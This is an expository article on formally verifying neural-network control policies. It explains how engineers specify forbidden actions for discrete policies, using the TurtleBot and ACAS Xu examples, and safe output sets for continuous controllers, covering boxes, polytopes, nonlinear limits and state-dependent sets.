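# Specifying Unsafe Actions for Discrete Policies and Safe Output Sets for Continuous Controllers

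## Policies, actions and the check of a single decision

A policy is a function that maps what a system observes to what it does next. In robots and autopilots, that function is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program runs the network through many trials, rewards good outcomes and adjusts the network's numerical weights. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, and engineers can rarely read them off the weights. Testing helps, but it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the network never takes a forbidden action on any input in a stated set. The proof requires a precise definition of what is forbidden, and the form of that definition depends on whether the network is a discrete policy, which picks from a finite list of actions such as forward, left and right, or a continuous controller, which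 outputs real numbers such as a steering angle.

### One robot with two action interfaces

A small wheeled robot can illustrate both kinds. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained networks to drive a TurtleBot 3, an inexpensive research robot, to a target in an arena without a map. The network receives nine numbers: seven distance readings from lidar beams (laser rangefinders) spaced 30 degrees apart with a range of one metre, the relative angle of the target, and the distance to it. Two hidden layers of 16 neurons each process these inputs, and the output layer produces a score for each of three actions: moving forward, turning left and turning right. The robot carries out the action with the highest score. Depending on the training algorithm, a score may be a probability or an estimate of how desirable the action is. The list of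 actions can also be finer. In *ROVER* (2025), the TurtleBot drives at constant speed and picks one of five turn rates.

A continuous version of the robot keeps the nine inputs and the hidden layers but has two outputs, a speed $v$ and a turn rate $\omega$. Instead of ranking actions, the network outputs these commands, which go to the motors unchanged. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes a real system of this type, a controller that steers a taxiing Cessna using a camera on the wing. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a fixed formula converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

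The discrete interface simplifies verification, and Amir and colleagues cite earlier work in which discrete controllers often outperformed continuous ones at robot navigation.

Inside, both versions of the robot are alike. Every layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds constants. The hidden layers then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Written out, the whole network is

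$$f(x) = W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2) + b_3,$$

where $x$ is the vector of inputs, the $W$s are tables of weights and the $b$s are the constants. The function has no curves in it. It consists of flat pieces joined at the places where some ReLU switches between zero and passing its input through, and most of what follows depends on that.

### The input region

A safety constraint needs an input region $\mathcal{X}$, the set of inputs over which it must hold. This region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every input, or another shape described by linear inequalities, because verification programs accept few other kinds.

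A box can represent sensor noise around one state, an attack on the sensors, or a whole class of situations. Suppose the front beam reads 0.20 metres and the sensor may be off by 0.02. The box then contains every front reading from 0.18 to 0.22, with similar margins for the other inputs. The same box also covers an attacker who can shift each reading by up to 0.02. A box for a class of situations might contain every state with an obstacle close ahead and free space to the left, whatever the remaining beams show and wherever the target lies. If the free space can be on either side, the class is a union of two boxes, and an engineer checks each in turn.

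Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that safety around a single state may coincide with robustness, the requirement that small disturbances leave the decision unchanged. Over a class of situations, the two differ. A good policy turns left in some of those states and right in others, so it would fail a requirement to always make the same decision, but the prohibition on driving forward still makes sense.

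A box may also contain combinations of readings that no real room would produce, so a failure found there could be physically impossible. This is a minor concern for the TurtleBot, because a robot without a map can meet practically any arrangement of obstacles. It is a larger concern for controllers that use camera images. The taxiing controller takes an image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers, and Katz and colleagues observe that a correct region would have to define, pixel by pixel, all images that look like a runway. They instead trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two other variables, and attached it in front of the controller. The region is then a box over four numbers, but the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce.

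### The constraint and two ways to test it

With the region fixed, the constraint has the same outline for both kinds of action:

$$\text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}:\quad f(x) \in \mathcal{S}.$$

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) state the general problem of network verification in this form in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. For the continuous robot, $\mathcal{S}$ is the safe output set, which contains the permitted pairs of speed and turn rate. For the discrete robot, it is the set of score lists in which no unsafe action has the highest score.

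Verification programs, or verifiers, commonly take the constraint in negated form. The user supplies the input region and a description of the bad outputs, and the verifier searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input that leads to a bad output. In the convention that Amir and colleagues follow, SAT comes with a counterexample, and UNSAT means that none exists, so the constraint holds.

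It is easy to specify the safe outputs where the unsafe ones are required. Marzari and colleagues define their output set as the unsafe outputs, but in their example of a robot facing an obstacle, they describe it by the condition that left or right scores higher than forward, which is the safe outcome. A verifier given this condition would report a violation for any input region in which the policy turns at even one point.

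There are two basic ways to settle the question, and a toy controller with one input and one output shows both. Let $d$ be the free distance ahead, between 0 and 1 metre, and let the speed in metres per second be

$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) - \mathrm{ReLU}(d - 0.2).$$

The robot's speed rises with the free distance to 0.2 and then stays there. The safe output set contains all speeds up to 0.5, so the constraint is true, and the task is to prove it.

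One method searches for a counterexample by going through the possible settings of the ReLUs, each of which is either off (output zero) or on (output equal to input). Once the settings are fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a fast standard technique, can determine whether any input yields a bad output. In this example, the first ReLU is on throughout the region, which leaves two cases. The speed equals $d$ up to a distance of 0.2 and equals 0.2 beyond it. The speed never exceeds 0.5 in either case, and there are no other cases, so the search proves that no counterexample exists. If the limit were 0.1, the first case would contain a counterexample, such as $d = 0.15$.

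The other method bounds the reachable output set, which is the set of all outputs the network can produce from the region. In the toy case that set runs from 0 to 0.2. Computing it exactly is impractical for larger networks, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, which is easier to obtain and always contains the true set but may also contain values that never occur. The simplest way is to push intervals through the network. As $d$ runs from 0 to 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.8. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives speeds from −0.8 to 1. This interval contains the true set, but it extends past the limit of 0.5, so it can't prove that the speed stays within the limit. It is too wide because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same $d$.

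The usual remedy is to split the region into smaller pieces and bound each one separately, which is called branch and bound. With two halves, the bound for the upper half still reaches 0.7, but with four quarters no bound exceeds 0.45, which proves that the constraint holds. The same procedure works for the discrete robot. It gives an interval for each action's score, and if the whole interval for forward lies below the one for left, forward can never have the highest score.

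Marzari and colleagues define a violation as a reachable set that lies entirely within the unsafe outputs, which means the policy errs on every input in the region. However, a constraint on every input fails if even one input violates it, so the test should be whether the computed set overlaps the unsafe outputs at all. If it does not, the constraint holds. If an over-approximation partly overlaps them, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only outputs the policy never produces.

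A verifier is sound if every constraint it reports as proved holds, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, as the toy controller showed. Random testing cannot prove a constraint, however many samples it draws, because the sampled outputs are only part of the reachable set and may miss outputs that violate the constraint. In the survey's classification, the solver Marabou is sound and complete, while several faster tools that rely on bounds are sound but incomplete, or are complete only when they split exhaustively.

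### Why exact checking is hard

The search method went through ReLU settings one by one. The TurtleBot network has 32 ReLUs and therefore up to $2^{32}$ settings, about 4.3 billion. Many of them never occur, and good verifiers discard large groups at once, but probably no method can avoid exponential growth in every case, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. One of these is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C".

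Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show how to build a ReLU network out of any such puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise, which is exactly what a clause does. For a negated variable, the network uses $1 - x$ in place of $x$. A final neuron adds up the clauses, so with $m$ clauses it reaches $m$ only if all of them are satisfied. Since inputs are real numbers, a value like 0.3 could spoil the correspondence. A further component, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) - \tfrac12$, prevents this, because it equals zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. To ask whether the network can output $m$ while all these components output zero is to ask whether the puzzle has a solution. An earlier proof, which Guy Katz and colleagues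 published in 2017, contained a faulty version of this last component that let intermediate values through. Sälzer and Lange repaired it, and the conclusion survived.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, notes that without them the check reduces to linear programming, and Sälzer and Lange add that it also stays tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound. The problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Having few inputs does not remove the difficulty either. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture about how long 3SAT takes, essentially no general method is better than going through the network's linear pieces one by one, which takes time exponential in the number of inputs.

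These statements concern the worst case, and verification can still succeed on small networks. Amir and colleagues used it to choose among 780 trained TurtleBot policies, all of which had reached their target in at least 96 per cent of training runs, and found faults that were not apparent from those success rates. The theory also gives neither discrete nor continuous actions an advantage, because a network with one real output may be a continuous controller or may compute the difference between two actions' scores, whose sign determines which action is chosen.

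### One decision and the whole run

Everything so far concerns single-decision checks, which examine one evaluation of the policy and ignore what happens afterwards. Closed-loop safety concerns the whole run, in which each action changes the next observation. A policy can pass every single-decision check and still fail over time. One simulated TurtleBot kept alternating between right and left turns and never reached its target, although each turn was harmless. To rule out such behaviour, or a slow drift into danger, a verifier needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, and must carry its over-approximations forward from step to step. Because of these over-approximations, some results in the taxiing study, where the verifier divided the possible states into small cells, show only that an unsafe state may be reachable. Single-decision checks take less computation and need no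 such model, but their value depends on whether the condition they test, such as "never forward here" or "never faster than this", keeps the robot safe later on.

The two interfaces differ in that condition. For the discrete robot, an engineer has to name the actions that are unsafe in a region and express "never chosen" in terms of scores. For the continuous one, the engineer has to separate safe from unsafe combinations of speed and turn rate, and going one metre per second too fast is a different kind of error from a wrong turn. What must the engineer write down in each case, and what makes it hard to get right, prove and enforce?

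## Discrete actions: forbidding choices by ranking scores

Because a discrete policy takes the action with the highest score, a ban on an action amounts to a comparison of scores.

### From forbidden actions to inequalities

Let $A$ be the list of actions, $U$ the unsafe action set, and $f_a(x)$ the score of action $a$ at input $x$. At least one action has to lie outside $U$, or no policy could obey the ban. The policy chooses a permitted action whenever the best permitted score is higher than the best unsafe one, so it is safe on the region $\mathcal{X}$ when

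$$\text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}:\quad \max_{a \notin U} f_a(x) \;>\; \max_{u \in U} f_u(x).$$

If the TurtleBot has an obstacle close ahead and free space on both sides, $U$ contains only forward. With scores of 1.2 for forward, 0.7 for left and 1.9 for right, the condition holds at this input because right scores higher than forward, even though left scores lower than forward.

The permitted action that outscores forward may also change from one input to the next. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 as the target moves from the robot's far left to its far right, and let forward always score 1, left $3 - 3t$ and right $3t$. The higher of the two turning scores is always at least 1.5, so the robot never drives forward. But left scores below forward when $t > 2/3$, and right scores below forward when $t < 1/3$. Trying to prove that left always outscores forward, or that right always does, would therefore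 fail even though the policy is safe.

Verifiers look for counterexamples, so the engineer has to negate the condition. It fails when the best unsafe score is at least as high as the best permitted one:

$$\text{for some } x \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and some } u \in U:\quad f_u(x) \ge f_a(x) \;\text{ for every } a \notin U.$$

Unsafe actions don't need to be compared with each other, because if an unsafe action $u$ scores at least as high as every permitted action, only another unsafe action can score higher than $u$.

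The negated condition is an "or" over the unsafe actions, and each of its branches is an "and" over the permitted ones. Verification tools accept this shape directly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that specifications in the annual contest between verifiers consist of disjunctions over conjunctions. In VNN-LIB, the query language of that contest, the ban on forward takes one line:

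`(assert (and (>= Y0 Y1) (>= Y0 Y2)))`

Here `Y0`, `Y1` and `Y2` are the scores of forward, left and right, and further lines give the limits of the input region.

If $k$ of $n$ actions are unsafe, there are $k$ branches of $n-k$ inequalities each, or $k(n-k)$ inequalities in total. For a robot with five turn rates, banning one rate gives one branch of four inequalities, and banning two gives two branches of three. Permitting only one rate gives four branches of one inequality each.

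Banning one action therefore produces as many inequalities as banning all but one, but a counterexample must satisfy all of them at the same input in the first case and only one in the second. If only forward is unsafe, the scores above are not a counterexample, because forward's 1.2 is at least left's 0.7 but less than right's 1.9. If only left is permitted, the same scores violate the constraint twice, because forward and right both score higher than left. The engineer can then split the proof in two, showing that left outscores forward throughout the region and then that it outscores right. Each proof is simpler, but permitting only left is a much stricter constraint on the policy.

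### Only differences between scores count

The robot takes the action with the highest score, so adding 100 to every score or doubling every score doesn't change its decision. A limit on the forward score alone therefore can't forbid driving forward. For example, the robot drives forward with a score of −5 if both turns score −6, but it turns left with a forward score of 50 if turning left scores 51.

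A verifier should therefore bound the difference between two scores rather than each score alone. Suppose that forward scores $z$ and left scores $z + 0.5$, where $z$ depends on the input and ranges from 0 to 10. The two intervals, 0 to 10 and 0.5 to 10.5, overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from them which action scores higher. But the difference is 0.5 for every input, which proves that left always scores higher than forward.

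Score scales also vary with the training algorithm. Amir and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and second-highest scores in about 4,000 decisions for each of three algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the value of each action, while Reinforce and PPO adjust the policy directly. Three quarters of the gaps were below 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. A gap of 1 would therefore be very unusual for a DDQN policy but ordinary for a PPO policy.

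They used these three figures as margins in their collision checks. A forward choice counted as a violation only if forward's score exceeded the scores of both turns by more than the margin for that algorithm. They describe this as common practice in searches for adversarial inputs, and it made the algorithms comparable. It also makes the check weaker than the ban itself. If forward scores highest by a typical gap, the robot drives at the obstacle but the verifier reports no violation. Even with the margin, 752 of the 780 policies failed at least one collision check, which makes that result stronger. For the 28 that passed, the proof shows only that forward's score never exceeds both others by more than the margin.

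### Ties

If forward and left share the highest score, the robot has to break the tie, and the specification should match how it does so. Amir and colleagues searched for inputs at which forward scores strictly higher than both turns, so they did not count a tie as a violation even before they added the margin. The safe condition of Marzari and colleagues requires a turn to score strictly higher than forward, so a tie violates it.

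The program that picks the action decides which version is right. NumPy, a widely used Python library, returns the first of several tied entries. In the TurtleBot study forward is the first output, so under this rule a tied robot would drive forward, and a search with strict inequalities would miss it. If forward stood last in the list, ties would be harmless. For a program that takes the first entry, the exact counterexample condition is

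$$f_u(x) > f_a(x) \text{ for permitted } a \text{ listed before } u, \qquad f_u(x) \ge f_a(x) \text{ for permitted } a \text{ listed after } u.$$

An engineer who doesn't know the tie-breaking rule can use $\ge$ everywhere, as the derivation above did, and count every tie as a violation. This can reject a safe policy but never accepts an unsafe one.

Exact ties are often too rare to matter, but a ReLU network can produce them over a whole region of inputs. If every neuron in the last hidden layer is off, the scores are the constants of the output layer, and two of those may be equal. Rounding can also make two scores that differ slightly in exact arithmetic come out equal, or even in reverse order. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that networks usually run in finite-precision arithmetic while solvers often treat them as functions on real numbers, and that version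 1.0 of the language gave users no way to state which they meant. Version 1.0 also had no precise rule for turning a query into a mathematical problem (a formal semantics). Version 2.0 adds both. One protection against rounding is to require that the best permitted score exceed the best unsafe score by more than the largest possible rounding error. This margin makes the check stricter, unlike the one in the TurtleBot study, which made it more lenient.

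### Ten properties for an aircraft

The best-known discrete policy in this field belongs to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal turning advice. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it in the memory of certified avionics hardware. Neural networks trained to replace the table need less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with a new solver. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

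Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The time takes nine values and the previous advisory takes five, and each of the 45 combinations has its own network. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary, and for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

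ACAS Xu selects the advisory with the lowest score, so every inequality is reversed. An input $x$ is a counterexample when an unsafe advisory $u$ satisfies $f_u(x) \le f_a(x)$ for every permitted advisory $a$. In the table below, $C$ stands for clear of conflict, and the last column counts ties as violations of any requirement about which advisory is selected.

| Requirement | Properties | Counterexample |
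|---|---|---|
| The score of $C$ stays at or below 1,500 | $\phi_1$ | $f_C > 1500$ |
| $C$ is not the worst advisory | $\phi_2$ | $f_C \ge$ all four other scores |
| The network does not choose $C$ | $\phi_3$, $\phi_4$ | $f_C \le$ all four other scores |
| The network chooses neither strong turn | $\phi_7$ | the score of one strong turn is $\le$ the other three advisories' scores |
| The network chooses $C$ or weak left | $\phi_8$ | one of the other three scores is $\le$ both of theirs |
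| The network chooses one named advisory | $\phi_5$, $\phi_6$, $\phi_9$, $\phi_{10}$ | any rival's score is $\le$ that of the named advisory |

Properties $\phi_3$ and $\phi_4$ are plain bans of the kind derived above. Both forbid the network from advising clear of conflict. In $\phi_3$, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying towards the aircraft. The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. In $\phi_4$, the intruder is at the same distance but flies in the same direction as the aircraft and more slowly, so the aircraft is catching up with it. Both properties cover 42 of the 45 networks. The other three apply when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and vertical separation will not be lost for at least 60 seconds, so a turn may not be needed yet. The choice of networks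 therefore helps define the input region.

The ban in $\phi_3$ is correct but covers very little. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and would meet in less than a second, so a turn that began then could hardly help. A network could satisfy $\phi_3$ and still give its first warning far too late, because the property does not cover the seconds before.

Properties $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ restrict the choice much less, although they look similar. Both concern an intruder that is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than the aircraft, where clear of conflict is the natural advice. Property $\phi_1$ limits the score of clear of conflict to 1,500, which can reveal odd scores but does not constrain the decision. If clear of conflict scores 1,400 and the four turns score between 900 and 1,200, the network satisfies $\phi_1$ even though it ranks clear of conflict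 worst. If clear of conflict scores 1,600 and every turn scores more, the network gives the right advice but violates $\phi_1$.

Property $\phi_2$ does compare scores, but it only prevents clear of conflict from scoring highest, while the aircraft follows the advisory that scores lowest. If clear of conflict scores 1,000, one turn scores 900 and the other three score more than 1,000, the property holds and the aircraft still turns unnecessarily. The solver found counterexamples to $\phi_2$ in 35 of the 36 networks the property covers. The *Reluplex* researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The property was therefore at fault, because it did not allow for this bias.

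The remaining properties differ in how many advisories they forbid, which changes what each constraint means. Property $\phi_7$ forbids both strong turns when the aircraft have ample vertical separation, and it covers the network's whole input range. Property $\phi_5$ concerns an intruder 250 to 400 feet away that approaches from the left, and it permits only strong right, so even a weak right turn violates it. Property $\phi_9$ requires strong left for a nearby intruder even though the previous advisory was weak right. These two properties specify the right advisory for a situation rather than only excluding dangerous ones. Property $\phi_8$ permits two advisories, and the solver found an input for which the network chose neither and its output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

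The definitions state the input limits precisely but do not say how to treat ties. Property $\phi_3$ requires that clear of conflict "is not the minimal score", which a tie for the lowest score would violate. Property $\phi_5$ requires that strong right is the minimal score. On an ordinary reading, a tie would satisfy this requirement, even if the software then picked another advisory.

ACAS Xu was still among the benchmarks in the 2025 contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe.

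### Each ban needs its own region

The ACAS Xu properties forbid "clear of conflict" in $\phi_3$ and require it in $\phi_6$, where the intruder is far away. Few actions are unsafe everywhere, so a list of forbidden actions is incomplete without the region where each one is forbidden. In the TurtleBot study, left and right turn the robot 30 degrees on the spot, and only forward, a step of 5 centimetres, can cause a collision. Amir and colleagues still needed three regions for forward, which they worked out from the dimensions of the robot and its sensors.

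The region for an obstacle straight ahead has these limits, with distances in metres:

- The front beam reads between 0.135 and 0.185. The lidar sits at the centre of the robot, so it can't measure anything closer than 0.135, and below 0.185 the robot collides within two steps if it drives forward.
- The other six beams read between 0.2 and 1, which leaves enough room to turn.
- The target lies in any direction, at a distance of at least 0.2, so that the robot still has somewhere to go.

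The regions for obstacles slightly to the left and slightly to the right are defined the same way, except that the short reading comes from the beam 30 degrees to that side. In all three regions, the constraint is that forward must not be the top-ranked action.

These limits leave out an ordinary situation. When the robot squarely faces a flat wall 0.17 metres away, the front beam reads 0.17 and the beams on either side read $0.17/\cos 30^\circ$, or about 0.196. That is below 0.2, so the state is outside the region for an obstacle straight ahead, and above 0.185, so it is outside the other two regions as well. The same happens for any flat wall closer than about 0.173 metres. A policy could pass all three checks and still drive into the wall. The gap comes from the reasonable requirement that the robot clearly have room to turn, and it shows how easily a set of boxes can miss a case that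 nobody meant to exclude.

The sensors cannot detect some other dangers. At 0.185 metres, neighbouring beams are almost 10 centimetres apart, so a table leg can stand between them undetected. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem for a robot with a continuous controller and the same arrangement of beams. They acknowledge that their written requirements may not cover every possible collision, so a policy can satisfy all of them and still hit something.

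The same work contains a discrete example that avoids fixed distance limits. In a simulated task called Particle World, an agent moves right, left, up or down and has a distance sensor for each direction. Its network has one output per direction, and the highest output determines where the agent goes. That output also determines how far it goes: the agent multiplies it by 0.055 to get the length of the step. With outputs of 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 0, the agent moves up by 0.044. The counterexample for a collision on the right is

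$$\text{right has the highest output} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.055\, f_{\text{right}}(x) > d_{\text{right}},$$

where $d_{\text{right}}$ is the measured distance on that side. The inequality compares the step with the free distance, so one property covers near and far obstacles alike, and nobody has to decide which distance counts as close. Here the absolute size of a score does matter, but only because the score doubles as the length of the step.

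Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on the task and examined the five best. None collided in 100 random trials, but all five violated the properties on some inputs. As in the TurtleBot study, a violation typically counted only if the wrong direction outscored the others by a margin.

Some researchers have looked for alternatives to drawing regions by hand. In the 2026 doctoral thesis *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari calls hand-designed specifications brittle and presents methods that collect safety properties automatically.

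### The permitted actions are all equal

A ban only separates unsafe actions from permitted ones. If moving forward is unsafe, the constraint treats a turn towards the target and a turn away from it alike. A TurtleBot that only turns on the spot would pass every collision check without getting any closer to the target. The constraint also treats a slight scrape and a full-speed crash alike if both lie in $U$.

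For this reason Amir and colleagues wrote further properties against endless turning. For a robot that alternates between right and left, the query contains two copies of the network, with right scoring highest in the first and left in the second. Each turn rotates the robot by the angle between neighbouring beams, so the second copy receives the first copy's readings shifted by one beam, plus one new reading at the edge. For a full circle, the query contains twelve copies with the same turn in each. These queries apply the same ranking inequalities to each copy and need no map of the arena because the robot stays in place. Of the 780 policies, 778 failed at least one of the six properties, three against collisions and three against loops.

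The two remaining policies still differed in how cautious they were. To measure this, the researchers placed the nearest obstacle at various distances straight ahead, always leaving room for a safe step, and used the verifier to check whether each policy could ever choose to move forward. One could do so with an obstacle just over 0.42 metres away. The other never moved forward with an obstacle closer than 0.88 metres, which could keep it from reaching a target near a wall.

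## Continuous actions: keeping the output inside a safe set

For a continuous controller, the constraint $f(x) \in \mathcal{S}$ applies directly to the commands. How hard the constraint is to write down and prove depends on the shape of the safe output set $\mathcal{S}$.

### Intervals and boxes

For a single output $u$, such as a steering angle, the simplest safe output set is an interval, $\ell \le u \le h$. To prove the constraint, a verifier bounds the largest and smallest outputs over the region and compares them with $h$ and $\ell$. Katz and colleagues took this approach with the taxiing aircraft. They sought the minimum and maximum command in a region, whereas earlier researchers studying discrete controllers had checked whether a particular action could occur there.

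Bounding each of a controller's $m$ outputs by an interval gives a box, which needs $2m$ bounds. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that derives specifications from data. The program produces only boxes of inputs paired with intervals of outputs. Jin and colleagues chose this form because it can express limits on control signals and verifiers handle it efficiently.

An engineer can also build a box into the network, so that nothing remains to prove. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, do this with two extra ReLU layers, which turn each original output $u$ into

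$$u' = \ell + \mathrm{ReLU}\big((h - \ell) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h - u)\big).$$

If $u$ is above $h$, the inner ReLU gives 0 and the result is $h$. If $u$ is below $\ell$, the outer ReLU gives 0 and the result is $\ell$. Outputs between the two limits pass through unchanged.

### Polytopes

A box limits each output separately, which doesn't work if the danger depends on a combination. Suppose the robot's two wheels are 0.16 metres apart, and a wheel slips if it runs faster than 0.2 metres per second. When the robot drives at speed $v$ and turns left at $\omega$ radians per second, its right wheel runs at $v + 0.08\,\omega$ and its left wheel at $v - 0.08\,\omega$. In a right turn $\omega$ is negative, and the left wheel is the faster one. If the robot never reverses, the safe commands form a triangle:

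$$v + 0.08\,\omega \le 0.2, \qquad v - 0.08\,\omega \le 0.2, \qquad -v \le 0.$$

A speed of 0.2 metres per second is safe when driving straight, and a turn rate of 2.5 is safe when turning in place. Together they would run the right wheel at 0.4 metres per second, so a box of allowed outputs that includes both values is unsafe.

The triangle is an example of a polytope, a set described by finitely many linear inequalities:

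$$\mathcal{S} = \{u : c_i \cdot u \le d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k\}.$$

Here $u$ is the vector of all outputs, $c_i \cdot u$ is a weighted sum of them, and each inequality corresponds to one face of the polytope. A command lies outside $\mathcal{S}$ exactly when it breaks at least one inequality. The constraint therefore holds if and only if

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; c_i \cdot f(x) \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

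and a verifier can settle it with one maximisation per face. Karg and Lucia write each maximisation as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which a yes-or-no variable records whether each ReLU is on. If a maximum exceeds its limit, the input that produces it is a counterexample. A discrete policy with only one permitted action leads to the same kind of search, because there too a counterexample needs to break only one inequality.

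The verifier should maximise the weighted sum itself rather than bound each output separately. Suppose that over some region the speed $v$ ranges from 0 to 0.15 and the turn rate is always $\omega = 2 - 10v$. The right wheel then runs at $v + 0.08(2 - 10v) = 0.16 + 0.2v$, which is at most 0.19, and the left wheel never exceeds 0.11, so the constraint holds. Separate bounds on the two outputs can't prove this because they also allow $v = 0.15$ together with $\omega = 2$, which would run the right wheel at 0.31. Bounding each score of a discrete policy separately fails for the same reason.

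The taxiing controller also needs a polytope. Its network outputs two estimates, the distance $p$ from the centreline in metres and the heading error $\theta$ in degrees, and the steering angle is $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$. A steering limit of 10 degrees therefore restricts a combination of the two outputs. When $p = 10$, the steering angle is −3 degrees if $\theta = -10$, which is within the limit, but −11.8 degrees if $\theta = 10$, which exceeds it.

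### A limit on speed times turn rate

Some limits are not linear. A vehicle that moves at $v$ metres per second and turns at $\omega$ radians per second accelerates sideways at $v\omega$ metres per second squared, and too much sideways acceleration can tip it over. Suppose a delivery robot can reach 4 m/s and 1 rad/s, and its safety limit is $v\omega \le 2$. It can safely drive straight at full speed or turn at the full rate at 2 m/s or less, but turning at the full rate at full speed gives $v\omega = 4$, twice the limit.

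In any box that respects the limit, the top speed times the top turn rate is at most 2, as with 4 and 0.5, or 2 and 1. Measured by area, such a box contains at most 59 per cent of the safe left-turn commands. No polytope describes the safe set exactly either, because a polytope that contains two points also contains every point between them. The commands $(4, 0.5)$ and $(2, 1)$ are both safe, but the command halfway between them, $(3, 0.75)$, has a product of 2.25, which exceeds the limit.

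A polytope inside the safe set approximates it closely, however. If $v + 4\omega \le 5.6$, then $v\omega$ is at most $2.8 \times 2.8 / 4 = 1.96$, because two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Together with the limits on speed and turn rate, this inequality keeps 97 per cent of the safe commands but excludes a few, including $(4, 0.5)$. A verifier can check it with one more maximisation. Right turns need the mirror-image inequality.

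### Sets with a gap

When an obstacle is straight ahead, a vehicle can pass it on the left or the right. Let $u$ be the steering angle in radians, negative to the left, and suppose that every angle between −0.2 and 0.2 leads to a collision. The safe output set is then the union of two intervals, $u \le -0.2$ and $u \ge 0.2$. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar case, in which an obstacle reduces a drone's allowed actions to two separate intervals.

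A counterexample to a union has to lie outside every piece at once. Here that means $f(x) > -0.2$ and $f(x) < 0.2$ at the same input, so the verifier can no longer treat each inequality separately. A discrete ban has the same structure, because the forbidden action must outscore every permitted action at the same input. For a union of polytopes in which piece $j$ has the faces $c_{ji} \cdot u \le d_{ji}$, a command is safe when

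$$\max_j \, \min_i \, (d_{ji} - c_{ji} \cdot u) \ge 0.$$

The minimum is negative if the command violates the constraint for any face of piece $j$, and the maximum is the value for the piece that fits best. For the obstacle, the formula reduces to $|u| \ge 0.2$. *Navigating Polytopes with Safety* (2025) uses this construction for positions instead of commands, and describes a crossroads as the union of two roads with two edges each.

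### Safe sets that change with the state

The forbidden band widens as the robot approaches the obstacle. In general, the safe output set depends on the state, and the constraint becomes

$$\text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad f(x) \in \mathcal{S}(x).$$

Each $\mathcal{S}(x)$ must contain at least one command, or no controller can comply. Working out $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is a separate problem, since it depends on how the robot moves.

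A single fixed set used in place of $\mathcal{S}(x)$ has to be safe at every state in the region, which can make it far too strict. For example, the toy controller's speed equals the free distance $d$ up to 0.2 and then stays at 0.2. If the robot must always be at least 0.8 seconds away from the obstacle at its current speed, its speed must satisfy $v \le 1.25d$. The controller satisfies this everywhere because its speed never exceeds $d$. But at $d = 0$ the only safe speed is 0, so a fixed set for the whole region would permit only standing still. Splitting the region allows higher speeds at larger distances, but the piece that contains $d = 0$ still permits only speed 0. The verifier can instead bound $v - 1.25d$, which is never positive for this controller.

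### Why a continuous network cannot switch sides

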